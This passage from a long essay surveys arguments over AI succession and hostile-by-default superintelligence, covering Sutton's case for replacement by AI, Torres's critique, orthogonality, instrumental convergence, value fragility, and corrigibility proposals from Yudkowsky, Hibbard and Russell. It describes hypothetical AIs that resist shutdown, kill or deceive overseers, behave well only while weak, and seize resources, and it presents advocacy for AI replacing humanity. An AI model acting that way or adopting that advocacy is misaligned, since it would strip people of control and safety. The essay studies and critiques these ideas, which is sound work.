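The first step is true today, but it does not show that countries could never agree on this one matter. The fourth is plausible when the gap in intelligence is large, but the smarter party would not necessarily push everyone else out. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that it should. People still try to postpone death, though it too has been inevitable. Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly.

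Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming humanity's replacement by AI. He asks people to take "the point of view of the universe" and see four great stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed entities. Plants, animals and people replicate without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of starting this latest stage. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified.

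The claim about design does not fit today's AI very well. Developers train their systems but cannot read out the resulting goals, so they are closer to parents than to engineers in the respect Sutton considers important.

Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. Sutton answered that most people have never controlled nuclear weapons or their own governments, that the world today is "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to have things their way because they were here first. Those are reasons to be open to change, but they do not show that this particular change would be an improvement. Patel made this point with the example of Russians who wanted to be rid of the tsar and got the Bolsheviks.

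Sutton has repeated the view to several audiences. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's evolution and recommended "decentralized cooperation" rather than a common purpose. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control, which the authorities would abuse. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also warns against keeping AIs in an inferior status, because they might eventually assert their place as our successors anyway.

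Other defenders put more weight on what the successors are like. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor*, the interviewer Daniel Faggella asks what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity, a phrase that implies some successors would not be worthy.

### Are minds replaceable?

Advocates of this view argue that moral value lies in minds rather than in species, and that machine minds could have as much of it as ours, or far more. They conclude that the world would lose nothing if machines replaced us.

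Even if minds are what matter, it does not follow that replacing humanity would be no loss. Killing eight billion people would destroy minds that matter, whoever came afterward. Parents who killed their child and then had a happier one would not have undone the loss. Replacement would be no loss only if minds were interchangeable, so that the value of a new one made up for the destruction of an old one. Some utilitarians accept this premise. On the person-affecting view it is false, because the new minds do nothing for the people who died.

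Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The process might involve mass murder, or only people freely choosing not to have children. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. On a further-loss view, the state is also bad, because it ends science, art and friendship and prevents the happiness of later generations. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be an improvement, though most of them reject killing people to reach it.

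Successors could make up for some of the further losses by continuing science and friendship, but not for the murder of humanity. The argument for succession is therefore much stronger when humanity dies out voluntarily than when machines kill everyone, as they do in the Shiva-Singularity.

People also dispute the first premise. The LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* argues that people may protect themselves and their lineage, and may have goals "without justifying them in 'objective' language". A parent does not have to prove that her child is better than other children before defending him. This is a good answer to the charge of chauvinism, but it also implies that an attachment to an AI needs no further justification. One commenter imagines somebody who comes to regard an AI as his descendant and is content to have no biological children.

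### What the successors would have to be like

If value lies in minds, humanity's successors must have experiences, or their achievements would matter to nobody. Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in the machines of the 1980s and believed it would grow into consciousness comparable with ours. The surgery he imagined, in which a program replaces brain tissue, could not have tested that belief. The program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue it replaces, so the patient would report no difference even if some experience had disappeared.

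De Garis's figures don't support this view either. He estimates that a hand-held artilect could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, compared with 10¹⁶ for a human brain. He also says that the best supercomputers of his day were already close to the brain's rate, but nobody considered switching one off comparable to murder.

Someone who judges only by expected value might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity's successors are conscious, provided that conscious successors would have more than a thousand times as much of whatever matters. But that person should still want to find out whether they would be conscious before replacing humanity. As Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste", a delay would lose very little of the future's potential value, while replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would lose all of it.

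Consciousness in the successors would not be enough to make the replacement good, because they might suffer or spend eternity on something no human would consider worthwhile. Many who fear this think human value is fragile, so a mind with most of our values could still make a worthless future. Patel suggested raising AIs the way people raise children, teaching them to be honest and refuse harmful requests without planning their lives for them. Sutton replied by asking whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. If there are none, it is hard to see what he means by taking the universe's point of view, or why anyone should call the new stage great.

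### Transcendence for those who want it

Succession might be good for the universe and still be wrong to impose on people who refuse it. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, because individuals could choose whether to augment themselves but could not choose to keep humans in charge.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes a middle position. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he says he would like to become a "transhuman superbeing" and would like everyone else to have the chance. But he would not want anyone to be forced, and he wants the "good old fashioned human race" to continue for as long as some people wish to belong to it. He doubts that human value is fragile, since it already takes many forms and has changed a great deal over time.

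Goertzel's position also reveals a gap in the argument for replacement. Even if machine minds are worth far more than ours, replacement is necessary only if the two cannot live together. Unmodified people could keep the Earth, or part of it, and the machines would give up almost nothing, since they would have the rest of the galaxy.

If Sutton is right that power flows to the most intelligent, unmodified humans would survive only as long as more intelligent beings allowed it. One reader of the LessWrong post *Varieties of doom* summarizes its view as being that there must be some successor, because baseline humans cannot compete. Goertzel mentions an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity as one possible safeguard, but people would still depend on the nanny.

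### Torres's charge

Torres argues that some of the people who warn most loudly about human extinction would accept it if posthuman descendants survived. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres says Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction and conceal this from their readers.

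The evidence is mostly Yudkowsky's remarks. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He has also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and mused about clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park.

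These remarks show that Yudkowsky does not think the survival of *Homo sapiens* matters above everything else, but they are consistent with his caring about it. He told Faggella that humanity does not face that trade-off, and he sees a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without upgrades to their brains. MIRI has also said that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that it wants humanity to build them once it knows how to do so safely.

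Torres concludes that our species dies out whether or not anyone can control the superintelligence, so neither outcome should appeal to people who are on humanity's side. But extinction by an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a massacre, while extinction under a controlled one might be a gradual change that people choose for themselves. Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, on which a voluntary and painless disappearance would not be bad. Torres's objection is therefore strongest where Yudkowsky's future might not be voluntary. If Yudkowsky's doubts about ordinary children became a rule, the species would end within a few generations, against the wishes of everyone who still wanted to have them.

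## The case that a superintelligence would be hostile by default

People who would accept being replaced by machines usually expect the machines to be better than we are. Yudkowsky once expected this too. The argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity unless someone specifically made it friendly comes largely from his reasons for changing his mind.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

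Yudkowsky was a teenager when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of several essays about his early mistakes, he recalls thinking it obvious that intelligence had a great deal to do with morality. He had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. So he concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

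By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since they have failed to discover what it is, they should build a superintelligence to find out. On this view, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was claiming either that this would be right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong. Yudkowsky later traced the mistake to an unnoticed assumption that by "right" people mean whatever would compel any mind to act. A machine might fully understand what people mean by "right" and still have no motive to do what is right.

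Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and deserved to know what he was paying for. Yudkowsky began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case superintelligences didn't derive their motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to treat morality as something an engineer would need to specify, but he still thought the fallback was unlikely to be needed. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he planned in 2001 to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

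He did not give up the old view completely until late 2002, while trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and came to see all three as "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes an AI of this kind as having a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The AI takes whichever action has the best expected result. With a different utility function, the same machinery will steer toward a different future, and it has no other part that could judge the new goal unworthy.

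In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts realizing that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He saw that he should have stopped and admitted he didn't yet know how to do this.

### A small corner of the possible minds

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, sets out the first steps of the general argument. Human minds, he argues, form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had the same layers, types of neuron and chemistry, however little the two seem to have had in common. People judge every mind by standards they learned from other people, so they tend to attribute human motives to things that lack them. Bostrom borrows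 Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that the alien would find her attractive, as a human might.

An AI's goals could be much stranger than an alien's. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food and injury, and perhaps about its offspring or its reputation. An AI need not have any of these as a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is much simpler.

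If the space of possible minds is this large, they can't all be kind. But developers don't pick minds from it at random, so we can't infer from its size alone what sort of mind they will build.

### Intelligence does not choose the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not judgment about whether the ends are worth having. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

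Bostrom also argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, even if those facts are objective and anyone who fully grasped them would want to act on them.

He allows exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical idealizations and as physical machines.

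Some philosophers reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but it is a modest claim. It implies that high intelligence would not automatically make a machine good, and leaves open which goals a real machine is likely to have. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine whose only goal is to count sand would not be harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he describes several "drives", tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His favorite illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives it a utility function that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

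Suppose the robot expects to win another 10,000 games if it keeps running, and a man comes to unplug it for good. If it lets him, it wins no more games. If it resists with even a one percent chance of success, it can expect 100 more wins, so it resists. If it thinks he will keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and its utility function doesn't subtract anything for murder. The robot doesn't need to fear death or feel anything about the man to make these choices.

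It would defend its goal for the same reason. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would expect to play less chess afterward, so it would resist the change. It could also use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, which would give it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. And it would want to improve its own design, because it would only have to make each improvement once to benefit for the rest of its existence. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that barriers would only give such a machine another problem to solve. If its designers stopped it from changing its own code, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden work.

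All this assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro argued that it would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on each trip without ending up better off by his own standards. Economic theory shows that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it maximized some utility function. Omohundro expected that a machine able to inspect itself would find and remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and fixing them takes effort.

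Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would interfere with their other plans. He restates the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival, better technology and resources.

Giving the machine a smaller goal might not help. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them, it will keep checking. An advanced machine could also obtain resources with very little effort. A single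 successful spacecraft that could copy itself would eventually bring in the material of a large part of the observable universe.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people might interfere with a superintelligent AI and that their bodies contain material it could use. So the AI could have a reason to kill everyone even if it had no ill will toward anyone.

He limits the conclusion to certain conditions. An agent with poor technology might use more resources expanding than it gains, and one with rivals of similar strength might have nowhere to expand. The original argument was informal, though researchers have since proved theorems about when optimal agents seek power. It was strongest for a single superintelligence without serious rivals.

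### Why better goals might not be enough

The obvious remedy, which Omohundro himself recommended, is to give the chess robot a better utility function. He compared the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess" and wanted designers to build in cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

A designer might start by subtracting points for murder, but the robot could then lock the roboticist in a cellar. If the designer also forbids imprisonment, the robot could frighten him, bribe him, or persuade his employer to fire him. Each rule blocks one harmful way to win more chess games, and a more intelligent machine would think of more such ways. To remove the problem, the designer would have to make the robot care about everything that people would mind losing.

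Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that giving an AI most human values might not be enough. He imagines that a mind with nearly all of them, but without boredom, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or the friend was real. A third might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and so make discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission could spoil the whole future by itself, but not that every omission would.

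Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. Any efficient agent will explore for a while in case there is something better to find, and once it has explored enough, it will keep repeating the best option it has found. He thinks people who expect every intelligent mind to get bored are confusing this useful habit of exploring with the human desire for novelty for its own sake, which evolution happened to give us.

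The fragility thesis goes further than the claim that human values are complicated. It holds that a machine that got 99 percent of them right could still produce far less than 99 percent of the possible good, so its designers would have no room for small mistakes. The thesis doesn't imply that anyone dies, however. The mind without boredom might keep billions of people alive and give them the same perfect afternoon forever. The argument that a flawed goal would lead to extinction also depends on the drives, and on a machine powerful enough to act on them.

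### Getting its way

Suppose the owner of the chess robot wants to switch it off for repairs, which will reduce its expected wins from 10,000 to 9,970. If it resists and fails, he will scrap it and it will win no games. Resisting is therefore better only if its chance of failure is below 0.3 percent. A weak robot will submit, and its owner will conclude that it is well behaved. If the robot later becomes so capable that it is almost certain to succeed, it will resist, though its goal has not changed.

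Bostrom makes the same point about the machine that calculates pi. People might make helping them its best way to get more digits. But if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying the human species, its conduct would "instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good behavior would not protect people, because the machine would have behaved well only because it was weak.

Muehlhauser and Helm write in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that an AI that improved itself might become so much more powerful than humans that they could not stop it from achieving its goals, which would be disastrous if its goals differed from theirs. People who hold this view don't claim to know how it would defeat humans. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to use plans that do not readily occur to us, and perhaps physics that nobody has discovered. We could predict that it would seek resources but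 not how, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

The conclusion depends on some of these steps more than others. Orthogonality is mostly a preliminary step, since someone could accept it and still expect developers to make every superintelligence kind. For the argument to work, the machine must keep pursuing some goal in the wider world, with nothing else in its makeup to hold it back. Its developers must also miss the fairly small set of goals that would be safe. And the machine must be so much stronger than everyone else that people can neither deter it nor repair it once they discover the mistake.

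### No evolved reason to love us

Anthony Berglas bases the case on natural selection. Parents love their children because parents who neglected them left fewer descendants. Human kindness may have a similar origin, since people who cooperated with their relatives and neighbors tended to do better. A machine has no human children to raise, and its copies do not depend on them. If machines compete to survive and spread, selection will favor whatever helps them do that, and Berglas sees no reason why love for humans would help.

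In this version of the argument, machines could start with all sorts of motives, and those that devoted fewer resources to people would gradually replace the rest. This could happen even if no machine were a perfectly consistent maximizer and no designer wrote down the wrong goal. But the argument assumes that people no longer decide which machines get copied. As long as they do, a machine can spread by pleasing them, as dogs have.

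### Grown, not crafted

Omohundro and Bostrom usually imagine an AI with a definite utility function, but the developers of today's systems never write one. Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the argument to trained systems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, describes modern AIs as grown, whereas people craft traditional software by hand. Developers therefore can't write the right motives into an AI or check the finished network for them.

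Training also affects motives only indirectly, through conduct. Two models can give a user the same honest answer, one because it aims to inform the user and the other because it aims for a high score. A rater who sees only the answers will give them the same mark, and the training algorithm will strengthen whatever produced each one. It can favor the honest motive only if the two models behave differently during training in a way the rater notices. So a developer who sees good conduct learns that the model's motives, whatever they are, lead to good conduct in the situations she tried.

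Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that this will go wrong is human evolution. Natural selection resembles training in that it repeatedly kept the genes that did best by a single standard, the number of copies they left in later generations. Yet it produced people who mostly don't care about that standard and care instead about sex, food, friendship and family. These used to go along with leaving more descendants, so no one could have told from people's behavior that they wanted these things and not the descendants. Then people invented contraception, and many chose to have sex without having children.

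Soares used a similar example about food on the podcast Clearer Thinking to argue that "you don't get what you train for." A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, because the sweet and fatty foods around them were good for them. Once people could invent Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat badly. Technology gave people more options, which turned a small difference between what they liked and what was good for them into a large one.

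*A lot of people want kids*, another page of the supplement, argues that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. Yudkowsky and Soares are replying to readers who object that humans can't have strayed so far from what natural selection favored, since so many people still want children. They grant that people may like the thought of passing on some of their traits. But they think most people would give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives if the technology existed, and they believe such technology is physically possible. They worry about AIs that care about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness.

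Suppose that training on people's approval left an AI with the goal of receiving grateful messages. While the AI was weak, helping people would be the best way to get them, so it would look friendly. A superintelligence with the same goal could produce the messages itself, in vast numbers, and would no longer need people to write them. Nobody can predict which odd goal training will produce, but on this view that hardly matters, because very few of the possible goals would require living, flourishing humans. The older claims about resources and survival then apply to this AI as they did to the chess robot.

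### What the book claims

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome and an "easy call", even though much else about the technology's future is hard to foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when someone will build a superintelligence or how it would kill us. The middle of the book tells a story about one such disaster, but only as an example.

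They accept that someone with a much deeper understanding of minds might build a friendly superintelligence, and Yudkowsky spent years looking for a way to do it. But they argue that nobody is close to that understanding and that companies should not proceed without it, so the book calls for a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on whether training gives AIs lasting wants of their own, and whether those wants drift away from what developers intended as the AIs gain new options. It no longer assumes that a programmer chooses a foolish goal, so proposing a wiser one can't answer it. The case also depends on developers having only one chance. They can retrain a model that misbehaves while they still control it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to appear only when an AI is powerful enough to prevent retraining.

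## The case that a superintelligence can be made friendly

Even if a superintelligence would be hostile by default, people could make it friendly with enough effort. Yudkowsky wrote the first detailed plans for a friendly one. Other researchers think a machine could learn good aims by watching people, or through its upbringing or training.

### Goals that the machine treats as guesses

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, after he had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would become moral on its own. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled that he had started by asking what would happen if the programmers didn't get it right on the first try. A machine that maximizes a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, just as the chess robot won't let anyone make it value checkers. He wanted a goal that people could correct even after the machine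 had rewritten its own code.

Yudkowsky proposed a machine that treats its stated goal as a guess about its real goal, which lies outside the machine. An ordinary program's goal is whatever the programmer typed, mistakes included, but this machine would treat what she typed only as evidence about the goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If she said she had made a mistake, that would also be evidence about the real goal, so the machine would have a reason to accept the correction. It would also examine where its goals came from and distrust any that it could trace to a bug.

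A thermometer measures a real temperature, but it is less clear what the machine would be guessing about. If it is guessing what its programmers want, a programmer with foolish or selfish wishes will produce a foolish or selfish machine. Yudkowsky later said that he hadn't come close to getting the theory right at the time, although he could see in it the foundations of his next proposal.

### What humanity would want

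Yudkowsky proposed that the guess should be about coherent extrapolated volition. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions than their actual ones.

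Besides accounting for missing facts, which is the easy case, the AI would ask what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says that he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. The AI would consider people growing up together because they change their minds by arguing with each other. If it extrapolated each person in isolation, it would get the wrong answer.

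The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people when Yudkowsky was writing. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Later generations would count to the extent that living people's extrapolated wishes included them.

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strongly people hold each wish and how settled it is, as well as how many hold it. A mild, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent, though he gave no formula for weighing them. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from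 destroying the cheesecake we have. Where humanity is undecided, the AI would leave the options open. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer or shut down safely.

Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days. He decided that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole procedure, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. The AI would run the procedure first, only to work out what humanity would want to run instead, which might be a different procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers' mistakes would then be temporary, as long as the first version worked well enough to find them. But he also admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each correct by its own standard. In that case, the programmers'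 choice of starting definition would have decided humanity's future.

An AI that overrules what people say they want in favor of what it thinks they would want sounds like a dictator who claims to know the people's true will. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously. He wrote that among humans, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because we are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of meddling. He thought a genie was different, since a genie that warns someone a wish is fatal and then grants it has more or less killed that person. That seems right for fatal wishes, but it is less clear for the many that are merely unwise. The proposal also depends on the AI being far better than any politician at extrapolating what people would want.

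Goertzel called coherent extrapolated volition "incredibly infeasible", though he thought it would make great science fiction. Yudkowsky never offered it as a way to build an AI. He thought choosing a goal was easier than designing an AI whose goal doesn't automatically wipe out the human species, and he compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets. So the proposal partly answers the complaint that "friendly" can't mean anything because people disagree, but it doesn't make a friendly machine any more likely unless someone solves the engineering problem.

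### Training a machine on happiness

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that a machine should learn what to care about. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because every law is ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. He proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognizer into a much more intelligent machine as its innate emotions, so that people's happiness reinforced its behavior and their unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict what makes people happy, so it could plan ahead to bring that about.

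Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since their deaths would raise the average. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and to have no interests of its own.

Yudkowsky asked whether an AI whose recognizer classed a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to truth, and argued that the objection assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

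Those assumptions don't contradict each other. In Hibbard's design, the recognizer supplies the values and a planner, which can be much more intelligent, works out how to satisfy them. The planner could know that a smiley isn't a person and still make trillions of smileys, because the recognizer rewards it for them. Hibbard had a better reply, which was that anyone who can build a superintelligence can also build an excellent recognizer of human expressions. Yudkowsky quotes this reply in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writings.

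But even an excellent recognizer can't determine why people look happy. In 2003 Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy his machine's goal. Better recognition might rule out the mannequins but not the drug, because a drugged person has a real human face with a happy expression. Yudkowsky added that the scheme would appear to work as long as the AI couldn't replace people or expected to lose if it tried.

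In work published around 2012, Hibbard stopped relying on rewards that reach the machine from outside and instead defined its utility function over its own model of the world. This removes one incentive for the machine to fool its sensors. A machine designed to make a camera register smiles can put a mannequin in front of the camera, but a machine designed to make people well gains nothing by doing so, because its model still contains a mannequin and no happier people. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* describes an agent that first learns a model of the world, then acts on values derived from the people in it. The paper won a prize from the Singularity Institute.

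The problem of getting human values into the utility function remains. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated it with Hibbard for three months in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard compared values to language. Linguists spent generations writing rules for language, but computers did poorly with those rules and better when they learned from large numbers of examples. He concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Language models support this comparison, since they can now discuss human values fluently. But Muehlhauser's answer that "capability does not imply motivation" applies to them too, because a system can learn what people value without caring about it, as a con man does with his victims.

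Hibbard also made an argument about extinction alone. He accepted that every way of combining people's conflicting preferences into one utility function is imperfect. But nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so any reasonable combination would rate it as terrible, even if a machine caused it to use our atoms. Muehlhauser replied that some philosophers would accept a painless extinction to end suffering, and that a machine could satisfy the preference for survival literally by keeping humanity alive in zoos, or lying on the ground attached to drips. Hibbard thought those philosophers were unrepresentative, and answered that keeping people in zoos would not be extinction.

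I think Hibbard had the better of this exchange.

 

More of the goals a machine could have would leave people alive than would give them a good future, but the machine still has to care about the values it has learned. Hibbard worried more about a machine that learned the values of its wealthy owners perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

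In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) said that his 2012 ideas were very similar to those in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and he took the agreement as a vindication. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design, with human preferences as what the machine is uncertain about.

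Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or show her the plan and let her switch it off. If she knows what she wants, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

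| The AI's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The AI leaves the switch alone because letting her decide is worth 6 and going ahead is worth 2, not because it has a special rule about switches. Its goal is to do what she wants, and her reaching for the switch is evidence of what that is. The chess robot resists being unplugged because its goal is already fixed, and the man's attempt to unplug it gives it no information about chess.

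The result changes if the owner makes mistakes. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the plan is good, and let *e* be the chance that she decides wrongly, whichever kind of plan it is. Going ahead is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and letting her decide is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*p* − 10*e*. So the AI prefers to let her decide only when

*e* < 1 − *p*.

The AI defers to its owner only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60 percent confidence, it will defer to an owner who errs up to 40 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it will defer only if she errs less than 1 percent of the time. An AI that learns by watching people will usually grow more confident, so its willingness to be switched off may decline as it gets more capable.

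Russell could reply that this is how it should be, because if the AI really does know what she wants better than she does, stopping it would be a mistake. But an AI with a bad model of her can be just as confident. Suppose it can represent only preferences about money, and she works long hours because she loves her colleagues. It will become almost sure that she wants more money, and when she reaches for the switch, it will treat that as human error. Ryan Carey made this objection with worked examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Russell's remedy is for the machine to give at least a little probability to every preference a person could have, so that enough evidence can always correct it. Nobody knows how to do that in practice. Developers of today's systems also have no place in the network where they could enter "satisfy human preferences" as the objective.

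### Raising a machine

In a 2010 essay on the IEET website, Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone would ever prove an AI friendly. He argued that a proof about a real machine would rely on the laws of physics, which physicists revise from time to time. It would also need a precise statement of the goal, and "friendliness" is fuzzy and keeps changing. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

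Goertzel also thought a proof was unnecessary. He considered a hard takeoff very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. People would have time to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build the "AGI Nanny". He claims that this decision would rest on much better knowledge than anyone has in advance, but he has never claimed that the approach is safe.

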